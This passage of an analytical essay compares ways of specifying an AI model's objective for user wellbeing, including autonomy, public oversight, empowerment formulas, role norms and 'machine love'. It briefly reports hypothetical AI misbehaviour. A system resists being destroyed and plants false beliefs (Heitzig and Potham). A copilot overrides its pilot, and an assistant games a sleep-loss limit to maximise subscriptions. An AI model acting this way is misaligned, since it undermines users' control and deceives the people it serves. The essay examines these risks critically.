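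Anthropic's constitution reaches a similar result in a different way. When a user wants help with something legal that endangers only her, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to weigh her welfare against her autonomy, and generally to favour her autonomy. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship adds to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while helping her find other support.

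These positions are sensible but leave the difficult judgements open. Mowshowitz thinks the Spec is a solid document, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI cut back passages telling the model to love humanity, a change the company described as retiring style guidance. Users had no vote on it. A company can change how it defines care for all its users at once, which is a good reason to want other institutions involved.

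### Letting communities or public bodies decide

Laukkonen and colleagues argue that no central body could define the good life for everyone without becoming paternalistic or authoritarian. They propose many legitimate centres of oversight, in contrast to China, where the law requires generative AI to conform to the "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party. Under their proposal, a community could add its own norms as a layer on top of a general model, and members who disagreed could copy the layer and change it, or leave. A parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Governments could define broad outcomes and license private regulators to check whether companies achieve them.

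Anthropic and OpenAI have run small experiments with public input. Laukkonen and colleagues describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited a demographically representative group of about 1,000 people to draft principles for a model. The model trained on these principles showed less social bias and did equally well on standard benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed some parts of its Model Spec that respondents disagreed with. It rejected some proposals, including ones on erotica and customised political content, because of the risks.

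The company kept the final say in both experiments, so they are better evidence that consultation is feasible than that anyone has shared power. We also can't infer from lower bias that the model was better for its users. If communities had real authority, someone would have to decide which community Dana belongs to. Her family may want her to keep the steady job, while her painter friends would probably encourage her to leave it.

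### A user who opts in and wants to leave

Suppose Dana chooses the coach on a Sunday afternoon and tries to switch it off at midnight on Wednesday. The right to override protects her from a coach she has come to dislike, but it also makes the mode weakest at the moment she chose it for. An assistant following OpenAI's Spec would presumably remind her of what she said on Sunday and then do as she asks.

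Public bodies sometimes allow people to bind themselves more firmly. In Britain, gamblers can register with GAMSTOP, a scheme that shuts them out of licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and they can't cancel during that time. The Gambling Commission requires online operators to take part. For most people, losing an assistant for six months would be much worse than losing online gambling, so any equivalent for Dana should be far narrower. She might, for example, set a one-day delay before the coach mode ends.

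Even Mill might accept a one-day delay that Dana sets for herself. He thought that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because doing so gives up liberty for good, whereas this delay ends after a day. But the delay should never prevent Dana from ending a conversation, deleting her data or getting urgent help, and she should be able to cancel it at once if she set it by mistake.

### A user in crisis

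Someone in a manic episode may insist that she has never thought more clearly. This is the strongest case for soft paternalism over leaving everything to the user. Anderson and colleagues cite reports of an assistant that stayed enthusiastic while people told it about mounting distress or lost sleep. They want the assistant to notice such patterns, slow the conversation down, say what it has noticed and, if necessary, suggest outside help.

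That protection can't depend on an opt-in mode, because the people who most need it may be the least likely to opt in. Developers have therefore set some limits for everyone. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that the company decided to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for its future models. Anthropic's constitution lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help if they show no signs of risk. It also has Claude point people to emergency services when a life is in danger, even if the business deploying it has instructed otherwise.

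How far an assistant should go depends on how well it can recognise a crisis. Suppose one conversation in 300 involves severe vulnerability, in line with Sharma and colleagues' estimate, and a detector catches 90% of such conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 3,000 conversations, it would flag nine of the ten serious ones and about 150 others, so 94% of its alarms would be false. Asking the users in those 150 conversations a question or giving them a phone number would do little harm, but locking them out or calling the police would do a lot. Doctors who detain patients against their will must also follow laws that provide for review and appeal, and an assistant's users have no such protections.

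### A child

Mill excluded children from his principle, and no serious proposal lets a nine-year-old decide for herself what is good for her. The disagreement is about who should decide for her. Parents know the child, and Laukkonen and colleagues' homeschooling package would give them a good deal of control. But a 15-year-old who doubts his parents' religion or is afraid of his father may need an adviser that his parents didn't configure.

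Feinberg argued in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until the child can exercise them. Parents may raise a son in their faith, but they shouldn't close off so many possibilities that he can't later choose for himself. This gives a public body a reason to set a minimum that no family's package can remove, such as honest answers about abuse and where to report it. Parents could decide a great deal above that minimum.

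Companies are already making some of these decisions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in August 2026 it clarified its principles on how models should relate to teenagers. Anthropic says in its constitution that its consumer app is for adults, but asks Claude to allow for the possibility that it is talking to a minor. An assistant often has to guess a user's age from their writing, and if it assumes too readily that users are minors, it will treat some adults as children.

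### A company that profits from use

Letting users decide what benefits them can serve a company's interests. Docherty and Biega argue that social media platforms adopted the language of "time well spent" partly because it makes wellbeing a matter of self-control. Users become responsible for using the product sensibly, and the company keeps the income from their use. A company selling AI companions could offer a coach mode that few users find, then blame lonely users for not choosing it.

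Company documents offer some protection. OpenAI says it doesn't want to optimise for revenue or for time on its products that doesn't benefit users. Under Anthropic's constitution, businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against the basic interests of the users it serves. Still, these companies are writing rules for themselves. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting its own "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm among its aims, alongside empowering users and preventing serious harm. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

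Outside oversight has its clearest advantage here. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose whether they optimise each mode for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes, so that auditors can compare each mode's behaviour with its stated aim. An auditor could ask how the company records Dana's cancellation when she has made her decision and no longer needs the assistant. If this counts as a failure on every internal measure, there is little reason to trust the company's statement about her wellbeing. Private regulators would need oversight too, since companies that can choose their regulator have an incentive to pick a lenient one.

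### A benefit that harms someone else

Ravi asks an AI system to help him write a message persuading his sister to lend him her savings so that he can paint for a year. The loan might be very good for him and ruinous for her. Refusing to help pressure her wouldn't be paternalistic toward Ravi, because the system would be refusing for her good, not his. Mill's principle permits interference of this kind, which aims to prevent harm to others.

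Neither Ravi's choice of mode nor his later satisfaction protects his sister. Anderson and colleagues therefore treat harm to others as a constraint on the wellbeing objective, and in their documents the companies also ask models to consider people outside the conversation. The assistant could still help Ravi write an honest request that states how likely he is to repay his sister.

A public body can represent the sister as well as Ravi, which gives it an advantage over both the user and the company. But communities can define harm too broadly. Dana's relatives might claim that her leaving a secure job harms the whole family, and a community that controlled her assistant could have it discourage her from leaving. Their disappointment is real, but if it counted as the sort of harm that justifies interference, Dana would be free to make hardly any choices about her own life.

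### Why choosing a standard does not settle the matter

Even if public rules cover emergencies, children and harm to others, and each user chooses a standard for the rest, someone has to decide what happens to people who don't choose. *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's study of pension saving at a large American company, shows how much a default can matter. Among employees hired after the company began to enrol people automatically, 86% took part in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, though both groups were free to join or stay out. If a wellbeing mode is off by default, many people will probably never use it, and if it is on, many will be using a standard they didn't pick.

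A company could make everyone choose before the first conversation, but it would still have to describe the options. Dana might choose "supportive" over "challenging" but "growth" over "comfort", although both pairs of labels describe the same two modes. If Infante and his co-authors are right, Dana may have no preference independent of the wording that would show which answer to believe. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer users, and say that these need auditing too.

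The company could measure how much the labels affect users' choices by randomly assigning users to see one of two sets. If 30% chose the coach under one set and 60% under the other, at least about 30 in every 100 users would have chosen differently had they seen the other labels. The company could hardly cite their consent as proof that they wanted to be coached. It could let users try both modes and ask again, but the trial itself might influence their answer.

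Letting the user or a public vote choose the default doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to write the question they answer. But some defaults are easier to defend than others. If Dana's assistant says goodnight at midnight unless she asks it to continue, the worst a mistake does is make her click once. If it keeps talking until she stops it, she may lose sleep by mistake, and the company may earn more as a result. The first default is better, and a developer can recognise this without knowing which theory of wellbeing is true. They only have to judge that losing sleep is usually worse for people than an unnecessary click.

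## Objectives that need no complete definition of wellbeing

Much ordinary help does not require a complete definition of wellbeing. A doctor can set a broken wrist without an account of the good life, and most friends help each other without one. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about AI assistants because people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways, even when it is unclear what would help most.

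The comparison is encouraging, but friends and doctors have advantages that an assistant may lack. A doctor choosing between a treatment that prolongs life and one that makes it more comfortable can ask the patient which matters more. A friend may have known Dana for years. Neither tries thousands of ways of talking to Dana and keeps whichever raises a score, as training does. An incomplete standard that works well when someone applies it with moderation can work badly when a system searches for its gaps.

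### Preventing harms that every theory recognises

The least ambitious proposal is a harm floor, a list of harms that an assistant must not cause or encourage. Harms are on the list because they are bad for people on every major theory of wellbeing, as Dana's loss of sleep is. If a fake gallery asks Ravi for £3,000 in advance to show his work, the assistant should warn him, whichever theory is true.

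Laukkonen and colleagues think AI research has focused too much on preventing harm, but they accept that harm is easier to measure than flourishing and that avoiding it is easier to justify to people with different values. Developers have also made progress in preventing harm. Early language models rejected almost no harmful requests, while recent ones reject more than 97%.

A floor still requires a judgement about how severe and how likely a harm must be before it counts. The theories agree that poverty is usually bad for people but disagree about how much poverty is worth accepting for a life of painting. If the floor covered any serious risk of poverty, the assistant would have to discourage Ravi from resigning, and a supposedly neutral rule would favour security over achievement. The floor is easier to defend if it covers only harms such as fraud, untreated illness and encouragement of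 self-harm.

Such a narrow floor doesn't cover Dana's case, because the assistant could reassure her every night for a year without breaking a rule. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a large region of merely "not-unsafe" behaviour, where nothing directs the system towards what is good for people. They also complain that developers tend to deal with harms one at a time, sometimes only after people have been hurt. Telling the system to minimise harm wouldn't solve this, because it could probably do that very well by refusing to discuss money, health or love.

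### Capabilities and empowerment

A more generous standard would have the assistant expand what people can do. The economist Amartya Sen proposed judging people's situations by their capabilities, or what they are actually able to do and be. In his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", he argued that income is a poor measure because people differ in what they can do with it. Someone who uses a wheelchair, for example, may need more money to get around as well as others do. Nussbaum later drew up her list of ten capabilities, while Sen preferred to leave the selection to public discussion.

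An assistant following Sen might show Dana how to keep her nursing registration during a year off, or find her a part-time job. Either would give her a real chance to paint while leaving the choice to her.

Computer scientists have a formula for something similar. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to future states of the world:

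E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s).

Here s is the present situation, A is a sequence of actions and S′ is the situation some steps later. I is the mutual information between A and S′, which measures in bits how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about what follows. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If Dana has eight possible actions and each reliably leads to a different situation, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Her empowerment is zero if the outcome doesn't depend on what she does.

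Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment without guessing the person's goal. In one simulation, heavy blocks surrounded a person in the middle of a grid, and a robot could move the blocks. When the robot tried to infer the person's destination and treated every square as a candidate, the person got there in 50% of trials, because the robot sometimes put a block on the destination. When the robot maximised the person's empowerment instead, the person got there in every trial. But if the robot knew that the destination was one of two squares, inferring the goal was just as reliable and took about half as many steps.

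Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot. They rewarded one copilot for how widely the craft's possible later positions varied, a rough stand-in for empowerment. People landed successfully in 33% of attempts with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the reward. When the reward had too much weight, however, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because landing would have limited where the craft could go next.

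An assistant that maximised Dana's empowerment might also keep her undecided. While she works at the hospital she can still leave, but once she has left she may not get her post back, so the assistant would have a reason to discourage her from resigning. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) give a similar warning in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* about a couple who want a child. Having one would leave them fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't obstruct them for that reason.

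Myers and colleagues measure effective empowerment, which depends on how people actually behave rather than on the maximum influence they could have. They prove that over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the average reward people obtain. The proof assumes that people choose fairly rationally and that their possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. The result is useful because it links empowerment to people getting what they want, but it concerns an average over all possible goals, so it doesn't guarantee anything about Dana's particular goals.

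These measures also don't depend on what the options are, so a choice between eight toothpastes scores three bits, the same as a choice between eight careers. Sen wanted people to be able to live in ways they "have reason to value", and deciding which ways those are requires at least part of a theory of wellbeing.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, come somewhat closer to Sen by counting goals a person could attain. Let C be the probability that she would attain a given goal if she had it, reduced for any delay. Her power is then

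log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum covers all her possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so a few reliable options count for more than many unreliable ones, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2.

The formula allows for human error. Suppose Dana is ten times as likely to choose the option she wants as any one of the others. Ignoring delay, the sum is 3 × (10/12)² ≈ 2.1 with three options, 9 × (10/18)² ≈ 2.8 with nine, and 30 × (10/39)² ≈ 2.0 with thirty. An assistant maximising this sum would offer her about nine options, whereas one maximising the original kind of empowerment would offer as many as possible.

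Such an assistant would also ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, but it would eventually obey, because otherwise the person could never attain the goal. That seems right for Dana's resignation letter. But the proposal is still theoretical, and some of its likely effects are worrying. Heitzig and Potham expect that the system would often stop people from destroying it, and that it might give people false beliefs about each other when this helped them attain more goals. They also expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, so they have the system favour high-scoring actions rather than always choose the highest-scoring one.

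*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea on people doing realistic programming work. It trained an assistant to complete code only as far as a language model could readily predict it, and to leave the rest to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a version without the training, even though it made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333). The problems came from competitive programming, where predictable code is mostly routine, but a predictable decision in Dana's life can be important. She will very probably renew her hospital contract, and an assistant that renewed it for her would remove a chance for her to decide to leave.

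Giving one person more control can also leave someone else with less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a bystander in simulated grid worlds where an assistant was serving someone else. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96% of the worlds. One everyday example they give is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms. The results are a good reason not to make one user's empowerment the whole objective, though the percentages aren't estimates for real offices.

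### The norms of a role

A career adviser who kept clients undecided to give them more options would be bad at the job. We can say this without a theory of wellbeing because we know roughly what career advisers are for. Building on this kind of knowledge, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system with a particular job should meet the standards of that job, and that a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant.

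Developers could teach these standards with existing methods. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people who compare responses during training often judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which one they would want for themselves, so the model already learns to approximate a standard.

When a pupil asks for the solution to an equation, for example, a good tutor usually gives a hint, although the pupil would prefer the answer. This norm does assume something about the pupil's good, namely that learning matters more than immediate relief. But generations of teachers, parents and pupils have tested that assumption, and a developer can adopt it without working out how much knowledge is worth compared with pleasure.

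For a hard choice like Dana's, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant accepts that the options may not be comparable. It helps her make an informed choice and stays neutral about the result, without pretending to know which option is better or trying to optimise her life. This is often good advice, but an assistant could also use it as an excuse not to mention that she has asked the same question for a month.

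The norms of a profession can also be wrong. In Donald Oken's 1961 survey of doctors at a Chicago hospital, about 90% preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In a similar survey in 1979, 97% of doctors preferred to tell them. An AI doctor trained to meet the standards of 1961 would have met them by hiding the diagnosis. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the standards to negotiate and agree on them, which would at least give patients a chance to object.

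Some of an assistant's roles are too new to have settled norms. For example, no profession offers a companion who is available at midnight, remembers every conversation and charges a monthly fee. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) analyses relationships by their functions, which include care, transaction and hierarchy. Dana's assistant provides care as part of a transaction, and the two can conflict. A friend would tell her to go to bed, which a seller has no duty to do.

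*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes that developers whose users become vulnerable and reliant should have the duties of a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, which are loyalty, care, good faith and candour. On a natural reading, loyalty would forbid a developer from training an assistant to use Dana's loneliness to keep her subscribed, and candour would require the developer to tell her if it had. Neither duty requires a complete theory of what is good for her. These duties give less guidance when a loyal developer doesn't know whether she should resign.

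### Spreading credence over several theories

A developer could also accept that nobody knows which theory of wellbeing is true. They would give each theory a credence, meaning a probability that it is correct, and look for actions that do acceptably on all of them. Suppose the developer has a credence of 60% in hedonism and 40% in an objective list. Each theory scores three ways of answering Dana out of ten:

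| Reply | Hedonism | Objective list |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort her | 8 | 3 |
| Challenge her | 3 | 9 |
| Comfort her, then help her set a date to decide | 6 | 7 |

If the scores are comparable, comforting her has an expected value of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0, challenging her has 5.4, and the mixed reply has the highest at 6.4. Many sensible friends would also give the mixed reply.

However, neither theory implies that a point of pleasure equals a point on the list. If a list point is worth three pleasure points, the totals become 8.4, 12.6 and 12.0, and challenging her scores highest. If a list point is worth half a pleasure point, comforting her scores highest. The mixed reply scores highest only when a list point is worth between 0.75 and 2.25 pleasure points. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that comparing how good something is for different people needs a justification beyond the mathematics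 of utility, and the same seems true of comparing scores across theories.

The developer could rescale each theory so that its worst available option scores 0 and its best scores 1. The mixed reply then beats comfort by 0.63 to 0.60. Suppose the developer now adds a fourth option, a pleasant lie about Dana's prospects that scores 5 for pleasure and 0 on the list. Nobody would choose the lie, so adding it shouldn't change the assistant's advice. But it widens the range of scores on the list, and comfort now beats the mixed reply by 0.73 to 0.67.

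An assistant that looks for a reply acceptable on every theory doesn't need an exchange rate between theories, because each theory can have its own threshold. If both thresholds are 5, only the mixed reply passes. If both are 7, no reply passes, and if both are 3, every reply does. Someone has to set the thresholds, and strict ones can leave the assistant unable to act. The rule that every possible self must gain can have the same effect. A theory that hardly anyone believes could also rule out every reply unless the developer excluded it.

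The approach is still useful for finding options. A developer who has only hedonism in mind may never think of the mixed reply. The approach also gives a reason to distrust an action that is very good on one theory and very bad on another, such as making Dana stop caring about painting.

### Machine love

Lehman (2023), in *Machine Love*, takes a richer standard from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm. In *The Art of Loving* (1956), Fromm treated love as a skill that people can learn, and described four parts of it. Lehman applies each of them to machines:

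- *Care* is active concern for someone's life and growth.
- *Responsibility* is being able and ready to respond to them.
- *Respect* is wanting them to grow in their own way, not to serve you.
- *Knowledge* is an understanding of the person that deepens over time.

Lehman wants AI systems to support people's growth and their relationships with each other, not to replace those relationships. This doesn't require a machine to feel love or pretend to.

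Lehman tested the idea on simulated people. In one experiment, a language model read a log of a person's activities and judged whether they were growing and flourishing. When a person repeatedly spent 280 minutes on social media between meals and work, the model judged that they weren't. This form of care relied on a general view of people, and it failed for a second group of simulated users, who spent as long online but had found communities that helped them grow. When Lehman had the system ask users about their experience before judging them, it could reliably tell the two groups apart.

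This demonstrates well why care needs respect, but it is weak evidence about real people. A language model played the users, following descriptions that specified how social media affected them, so asking them only recovered what Lehman had already written. A real person with a compulsive habit may insist that it enriches her life. The prototype also told a user that it was "sorry to hear" about their feelings, although Lehman would rather such systems didn't simulate emotion.

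Caring about Dana would lead an assistant to notice that she has been stuck for a month, and respecting her would lead it to ask what she makes of this. If it knew her well enough, it might learn that her family thought art was for richer people. The standard works less well for someone who doesn't want to grow. A retired colleague of Dana's may want only pleasant conversation about gardening, and an assistant that cared about his development could become tiresome. Respecting him would mean stopping, but Lehman gives no rule for how much respect should limit care, and a rule precise enough to settle every case would need much of the theory of wellbeing that the proposal tries to avoid.

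Lehman expects a set of linked principles to be harder to exploit than a single number. That advantage disappears if developers reduce the principles to a single number. In one of Lehman's experiments, the system optimised a simulated environment for the probability that a language model would describe the person as flourishing. The simulated person did better, but with a more capable system and a real user, that probability would be another proxy the system could exploit.

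### Constraints, guides and quantities to maximise

The table applies the four tests for an adequate objective to the five proposals.

| Standard | Ranking | Evidence | Optimisation | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm floor | Only separates unacceptable outcomes from the rest | Good for sudden harms, poor for slow ones | Fails, because refusing to help scores well | Easy, if the list is short |
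| Capabilities and empowerment | Empowerment ranks situations, but a list of capabilities needs weights | Good in small simulations, difficult for a whole life | Fails, because keeping options open can beat using them | Likely, until she wants to commit herself |
| Role norms | Ranks replies better than lives | People who know the role can judge replies | Fails if the system learns to impress its judges | Likely, if she chose the role and accepts its norms |
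| Several theories | Needs exchange rates or thresholds | Needs a measure for each theory | Resists some tricks, but not errors that the measures share | Depends on who sets the credences |
| Machine love | Leaves conflicts to judgement | Relies heavily on what she says | Fails if a model's verdict becomes the reward | Likely, if she wants to grow |

None of these objectives is a good quantity to maximise, but some work better as constraints. Harm floors suit this role because a constraint only has to put the boundary in the right place, without ranking the many acceptable lives on one side of it. Protecting capabilities can also be a constraint. An assistant could be forbidden to remove important options without the person's informed agreement. This rule would let Dana resign but stop the assistant from making her unable to manage without it. Heitzig and Potham mention a similar use of their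 measure, in which a system pursues some other aim without letting human power fall, though they warn that there may be no action that satisfies such a rule.

Role norms and Fromm's principles work better as guides to judgement, because both have to be interpreted for each person. Using several theories mainly helps to check that judgement. If the assistant's preferred reply would be terrible according to a theory that many thoughtful people hold, the assistant should look for another reply or ask Dana.

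A constraint does not make a system safe if the objective it limits is unsafe. Suppose a company trains an assistant to maximise subscriptions but forbids it to keep users talking once they have lost more than an hour's sleep. A capable system would learn to keep them talking until they had lost just under an hour.
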